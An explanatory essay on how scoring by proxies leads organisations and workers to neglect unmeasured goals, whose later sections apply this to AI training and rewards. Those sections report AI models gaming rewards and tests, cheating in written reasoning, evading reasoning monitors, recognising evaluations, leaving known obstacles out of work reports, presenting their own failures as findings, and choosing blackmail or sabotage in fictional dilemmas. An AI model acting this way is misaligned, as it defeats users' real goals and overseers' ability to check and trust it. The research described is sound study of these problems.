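An industry can shift toward what is measured even if no organisation changes what it does. If hospitals with low scores close and others copy the survivors, the remaining hospitals will be those that were best at scoring. Something similar happens in a factory when a piece rate drives out careful workers.

Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated this process. Each competitor has a level of effort and a direction, which can point toward the measure, toward the goal or somewhere in between. If the measure and the goal are 45 degrees apart, a competitor who puts effort e into a direction θ degrees from the measure produces

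measured score = e·cos θ

value to the goal = e·cos(45° − θ)

With one unit of effort, a competitor who aims only at the measure scores 1 and contributes 0.71 to the goal. These numbers are reversed for a competitor who aims only at the goal, who therefore needs 41 percent more effort to match the first one's score. That doubles the burden, which rises with the square of effort.

In the standard version, 100 competitors adjust their effort each round, and the 90 with the lowest scores each have a 10 percent chance of removal. A copy of a randomly chosen winner, with a slightly altered direction, replaces each one removed. Competitors who aim at the goal tend to give up or disappear, so the average direction moves toward the measure. It stops short of the measure because competitors also get some satisfaction from serving the goal and so are willing to work harder for it.

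Fiercer competition speeds up the drift but hardly affects where it ends. The end point depends on the angle between the measure and the goal and on how much competitors care about the goal. When Braganza let competitors choose their direction as well as their effort, the competitors ended up about twice as far from the measure. Evidently, people who care about the goal can resist the drift better if they are free to change how they work.

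The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, and few hospitals or schools face a closure risk near 10 percent each round. The nursing-home evidence supports the weaker claim that competition makes organisations respond more to what outsiders can see. *Does information matter* found that homes with more competitors improved their quality more after quality data were published. Chen and Dillender found that homes in competitive areas also increased their staffing more for inspections, so competition seems to have strengthened both a useful response and a wasteful one. English hospitals barely competed under the waiting-time targets, but their managers could be fired, so a similar selection could have worked on managers even though the hospitals stayed open.

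### Professional norms and broader scorecards

Nonprofit organisations offer a partial test of whether commitment to the work protects what isn't measured. They can't pay profits to owners, so they should have less reason to neglect care that outsiders can't see. The 1,035 nonprofit nursing homes in Lu's sample had fewer citations than the for-profit homes. But when Medicare published its scores, published and unpublished quality changed in much the same way at both kinds of home.

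This fits the multitask model, in which ordinary conscientiousness isn't enough to prevent a decline. Nonprofits that relied more on donations tended to do worse on the unpublished measures, perhaps because donors look at the published scores. That result is less certain, since only 542 of the nonprofits reported their donations. Chen and Dillender did find a difference by ownership, with for-profit homes adding more staff hours during inspections.

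Another remedy is to measure more. A British distributor of heating and plumbing products used to base managers' bonuses on their branch's profit. According to IZA World of Labor, this led managers to time their investments to suit the bonus and gave them a reason to take business from neighbouring branches. The company then adopted 16 equally weighted measures, but profits rose only in branches with experienced managers.

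The list of measures was long because the design committee couldn't agree on a shorter one. Each of the sixteen measures counted equally towards the score, whatever its value to the company, so managers still faced Ridgway's problem of judging how much of one thing to give up for another. Experience may have helped them judge this, but the company hadn't assigned managers to branches at random, and the experienced ones may have run branches with more room to improve.

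### Choosing a manager who disagrees with the board

If a scorecard depends on its user's judgement, a board might do better to think about whom it appoints. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that the best choice may be someone who doesn't share the board's priorities.

Suppose a hospital's board wants to divide its budget equally between treatment, which it can measure well, and prevention, which it can't. The manager knows better than the board which will do more good this year. Bonuses encourage the manager to act on that knowledge, and the bonus for treatment should be larger because its measure is better. But the larger bonus draws money away from prevention every year. The board could reduce that bonus, but then the manager would have less reason to act on good information about treatment. Raising the bonus for prevention would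 mostly reward whatever improves its poor measure.

The remedy is a manager who would spend more than half of the budget on prevention if there were no bonuses. In the model, the manager gives prevention the share

a = m + (b₁ε₁ − b₂ε₂)/c

where m is the share the manager would choose without bonuses, and b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates for prevention and treatment. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ are how much spending on each raises its measure this year, with an average of 1, and c is how much the manager dislikes departing from m. The average share is therefore m + (b₁ − b₂)/c, which is less than m whenever treatment earns the larger bonus.

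If all the random terms have a standard deviation of 1, the best manager's preferred share exceeds the board's by

(ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between the measure of prevention and its true result, ρ₂ is the same correlation for treatment, and k is how costly it is for the hospital to depart from the board's preferred split. The table uses c = k = 1, ρ₁ = 0.1 and ρ₂ = 0.9.

| | Manager who agrees with the board | Best manager for the board |
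|---|---|---|
| Share for prevention without bonuses | 50% | 70% |
| Bonus rate for prevention | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Bonus rate for treatment | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average share for prevention with bonuses | 37% | 50% |
| Net gain over an agreeing manager with no bonuses | 15.2% | 16.5% |

The biased manager's preference exactly offsets the average effect of the bonuses, so the board gets the split it wanted and can also reward treatment more strongly. Large financial bonuses at an organisation that claims a social mission may therefore be there to restrain a manager who cares about the mission more than the board does, so they don't prove that the mission is insincere.

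The improvement is small in this example, even though one measure is excellent and the other nearly useless. It disappears if the two activities are equally well measured and equally unpredictable, or if the manager knows nothing useful that the board doesn't. A bias that is too strong does harm, because the manager spends too much on the favoured activity. Chaigneau and colleagues assume that the board can tell how biased a candidate is, which may be difficult in an interview. They don't test the model with data on real appointments.

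Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in a separate job, but that wouldn't work here because somebody has to divide the whole budget. Better measurement would still help. If the correlation for prevention rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the best manager would be one who wanted to spend 60 percent of the budget on prevention instead of 70.

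## When the one being measured is an automated system

A language model doesn't get tired or hope for a promotion, but the developer who trains it to write software still has to decide what to score. Some qualities are much easier to score than others. A computer can test code in seconds, whereas somebody has to read it to judge whether other programmers could maintain it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, the rule that scores what an AI system does, to a contract that sets out what a worker earns for each result. Neither can cover everything. People who draft contracts fail to foresee some circumstances, leave out others to save trouble, and can't include terms that no court could verify. Developers have the first two problems as well, and they have some goals that no known training method can turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell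 and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat an incomplete reward as a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. The designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for making room for other drivers. Following the multitask model, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may need to weaken the reward for speed so that a much less reliable reward for cooperation can have an effect. Sometimes it may be best not to reward an easily measured result at all.

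A model's designer has a simpler problem than an employer in one way, because a model doesn't need compensation for risk and only the trade-off between tasks remains. But a designer who withholds a reward can't count on a human worker's ordinary willingness to do a decent job, because the model will do whatever its earlier training has made likely.

### How an omitted good falls to its minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when a reward that leaves something out must eventually do harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward depends on only some of them. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. A state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. C represents a shared limit, so once C(s) reaches 0, increasing one attribute means decreasing another.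 Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Their example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the sum of the squares of the four amounts cannot exceed 100. The system is rewarded only for revenue and the quality of engagement.

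Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Diversity and well-being fall from the start, but at first the service gains more than it loses. The total peaks when all four amounts are equal. After that, the reward can still rise by 41 percent, and the total falls below its starting level.

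Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If diversity were still above its floor, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed part of the shared limit to gain a little more revenue. This would raise its reward, so it can't have been in its final state.

Ending at the floor may do limited harm, as in the table, where value falls by only 1.9 units from the start. The second theorem gives the condition for much worse results. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually drive utility at least that low if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor, whichever attributes the reward includes. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes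 it either impossible or worse than that level. This condition is met, for example, when each additional unit of a good is worth less and less relative to how much of the limit it uses, and some technical conditions also hold.

The theorems also assume that the robot keeps going until it can't raise its reward any further, and that it places no value on anything the reward omits. The factory worker stopped cutting back on checking when further neglect would have bothered her more than the money was worth, but the robot has no such reason to stop.

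The shared limit matters most, because the robot would have a reason to preserve diversity if more diverse content also brought in more advertising revenue. The model's assumption that giving up any good always makes room for others rules this out. The corresponding assumption in the multitask model is that the cross term is positive.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any increase in a suitably weighted reward also increases value. This is hard because the list of attributes is long and nobody knows all of it. The second is to keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. In the table, the designers would reward revenue and engagement until all four amounts reached 5, and then stop. The second remedy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world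 slowly enough for people to respond.

### Rewards in training and targets in instructions

A developer's reward affects a model differently from a user's target. In training, the model produces many answers, a program or a person scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A finished model usually gets no further reward, but it keeps the habits it learned in training.

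A target in a finished model's instructions, such as "resolve at least 50 complaints a day", is part of the text the model responds to and does not change those internal numbers. The response depends on how training has shaped the model to treat such text. If the user deletes the target, its effect should disappear from the next task. A written target is therefore more like the goals that Staw and Boettger gave their student proofreaders than like a piece rate.

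Training rewards and written targets also call for different experiments. A developer could test whether a training reward causes neglect by training copies of one model with and without the reward, then comparing them on an audit measure. Anyone with access to the finished model could test whether a written target causes neglect by running the same tasks with and without the target.

### The six conditions applied to a model

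The first condition for substantial effort substitution, that the efforts compete, can hold even for an agent that doesn't get tired. An AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering questions) usually has limited computing time for a job and a maximum answer length. Training is limited too, since a developer can afford only so many practice problems. If those problems reward only passing tests, training doesn't directly reward readable code. But readable code may be easier to get right, in which case training for one goal would help with the other.

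*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a case where a duty didn't conflict with a task. In its simulated rescue missions, one agent followed a rule against entering hazardous areas, and another considered only its assigned task. The rule-following agent completed more of its task (0.813 compared with 0.726) because each trip through a hazard added a delay. The result depends on that delay and on the task-focused agent taking short routes without allowing for it.

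The second condition is that the principal can't see the neglected good and the agent knows it. During training, a model doesn't need to know who is watching, because if nothing scores readability, the reward won't preserve it, except by accident. With a finished model, it matters more whether it can tell a test from real use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report in which OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the previous version. An audit that a model can recognise has the same weakness as the US Postal Service's test letters.

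For a training reward, the strength of the incentive (condition 3) is roughly how hard and how long the training pushes toward a higher score. The theorems assume it pushes as far as possible. Real training stops sooner, and the second row of the table shows that stopping early can leave everyone better off. The strength of a written target is harder to define because it has no rate of pay.

Habits from earlier training take the place of unpaid motivation, the fourth condition. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional ethical dilemmas. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas they could send messages and take other actions. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back in this unfamiliar setting on patterns from pretraining,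 the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. That text includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. A Claude model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training can change these habits. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They also found that improvements of this kind lasted through later training with rewards. This suggests that a model can have something like conscientiousness that doesn't depend on a current reward. But Anthropic's reward-based training includes safety exercises, so the result doesn't show that good habits would survive a reward that discouraged them, as a piece rate discourages workers from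 checking their work.

Condition 5, slack to reallocate, fails if a model never writes documentation, because it then has no effort to shift from documentation to passing tests. The condition may also fail if the model has enough computing time to write the documentation and pass the tests.

The last condition is that no later reward protects the neglected good. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate it with a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel guilty. A robot with the same reward per box has no reason to avoid the vase. A developer who finds the broken vase can change the reward for the next round of training, but that doesn't deter the robot from breaking it in the first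 place. To be deterred, the robot would have to anticipate the change, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard their own ideas about such systems as more speculative.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests it had to pass, and it passed all of them in 38 percent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

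METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that the projects couldn't have merged any of them into their shared code without substantial further work. Even the submissions that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs.

| Fault | Found in the 11 that failed the tests | Found in the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
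| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

METR found a gap between the test and real use. If the agent had passed tests by neglecting everything else, the submissions that passed should have had more of the other faults, but they had about as many as those that failed. With only four submissions in one group, this comparison can't rule out a trade-off. It also can't show what training did to the model, because it covers several attempts by one model.

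METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) describes a larger study, in which four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test for comparing models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 solutions by human programmers that their projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each piece of code. They approved only 68 percent of the human solutions, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests.

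In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of 95 problems, and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. The maintainers' approval also rose, which suggests that developers did not achieve this gain by sacrificing quality. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Sonnet 4.5 but had substantially worse code quality than Anthropic's models, so models with similar test scores can differ in quality.

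Approval still seemed to rise, but 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this difference is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR also notes that the models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

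### A safety test and a separate audit

Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing this directly, because they changed a model's training and then used measures that the training hadn't targeted. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in their test. The average rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1 percent.

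But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. In another set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself had nothing to gain from misbehaving. This set produced about the same improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on an automated audit.

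The first result resembles the gains on high-stakes school tests that did not appear on low-stakes ones. It shows how a test can become a less reliable indicator, but not that the training made the model worse at anything. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the model on examples rather than scoring its answers, though they report similar effects when they used the same scenarios with rewards.

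### Models that tie on benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. People grade the results against the standards for human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22 percent of the trials produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

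The next month, Hong (2026) reported on the newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65 percent on the hand-graded work, 17 points below Fable. Neither model fully met the standard for an employee on any task.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Yet both OpenAI models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's hand-graded work. This would be expected if OpenAI had trained the newer model in ways that help mainly on benchmarks. But Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, so its tasks may have changed between the two rounds. The unchanged average also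 doesn't show that the newer model got worse at this work.

The 17-point difference is also hard to interpret because nobody outside the two companies knows what each one rewarded. OpenAI may have concentrated on benchmarks, or Anthropic may have put more work into open-ended tasks. The index may also give more weight to skills that Epoch's staff rarely need. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare training aimed at benchmarks to teaching a high school student to the SAT, but they list it as one of several explanations. Another is that benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to grade, which would produce a gap even if no developer had trained a model with a benchmark in mind.

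### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, is usually closer to gaming than to effort substitution. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system steered the boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This was both gaming and effort substitution, because circling added nothing to the goal and used up time in which the boat could have raced.

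In other cases the shortcut takes almost no effort. During METR's 2025 comparison, the agent sometimes found the human programmer's finished solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that bugs in test environments sometimes let agents score without doing the task. Other bugs make a task impossible, which can make a model look worse than it is.

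METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating. Such a review can catch shortcuts that a score alone would miss, but only if the system writes out the relevant reasoning. According to the OpenAI report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

The same report includes a result closer to a decline in an unmeasured quality. GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model released with it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of good conduct, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Rewarding work that looks complete could cause this, but so could many other changes between versions, and the passage thezvi quotes doesn't identify a cause.

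In a second post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi argues that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and much worse at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with. The complaint fits the multitask model well, but it rests on users' impressions, and people disappointed by a new AI model are probably more likely to describe their experience.

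### Agents with a target and a duty

The most direct experiment on written targets would give an agent a number to reach and other duties that don't count toward it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents a performance target, but their instructions add ethical and safety rules rather than other duties. AI judges then read a full record of each agent's actions and rate its misconduct from 0 to 5.

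On the scale, an agent should score at least 3 if it puts the target ahead of the rules in a way that makes the results less correct or less safe. It scores 0 if it refuses the task on ethical grounds, or if it does honest work and happens to benefit from a faulty checking program, even if it noticed the fault.

A high score shows that the agent broke a rule while pursuing a target. To show that the target was the reason, researchers would have to give the same agent the same job and rules without the target. An agent that falsifies records in both versions is careless or badly trained, but it hasn't shifted effort toward the measure. The scale also mainly covers serious misconduct. Ordinary effort substitution would be subtler. An agent might close more complaints but write slightly less helpful replies, and someone would have to grade the replies to detect the change.

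### Gains on both counts

There is a good case against applying the multitask model to AI at all. A factory worker has limited energy, but a developer can add computing power, and a better AI system may write code that is both more correct and more readable. METR's maintainers saw test scores and code quality improve together.

AI agents have also improved at paid freelance work. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on real projects with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well rose from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a figure of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Either developers improved more than what a computer can grade, or their improvements there carried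 over to work it can't grade.

In the recommendation service example, such gains can occur even when effort is badly divided. Suppose the designers quadruple the service's shared limit from 100 to 400. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement would reach 14.1 units of each, for a total value of 28.3. That is more than the best possible total under the old limit, but diversity and well-being would still be at zero. Dividing the new limit equally among all four goals would have produced 40. People can miss this shortfall because they compare the result with the past.

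The weakness in this reply is that the maintainers saw quality go up, whereas diversity and well-being collapse in the example. The theorems don't allow an omitted good to increase in a final state. Either training stopped well short of the limit, or developers rewarded quality too, or code that passed tests also tended to be good. In the first two cases, training harder on tests alone could still damage quality. We can't tell from the reviews which explanation is right, because they don't show how readable the newer models' code would have been if their developers had given readability more weight.
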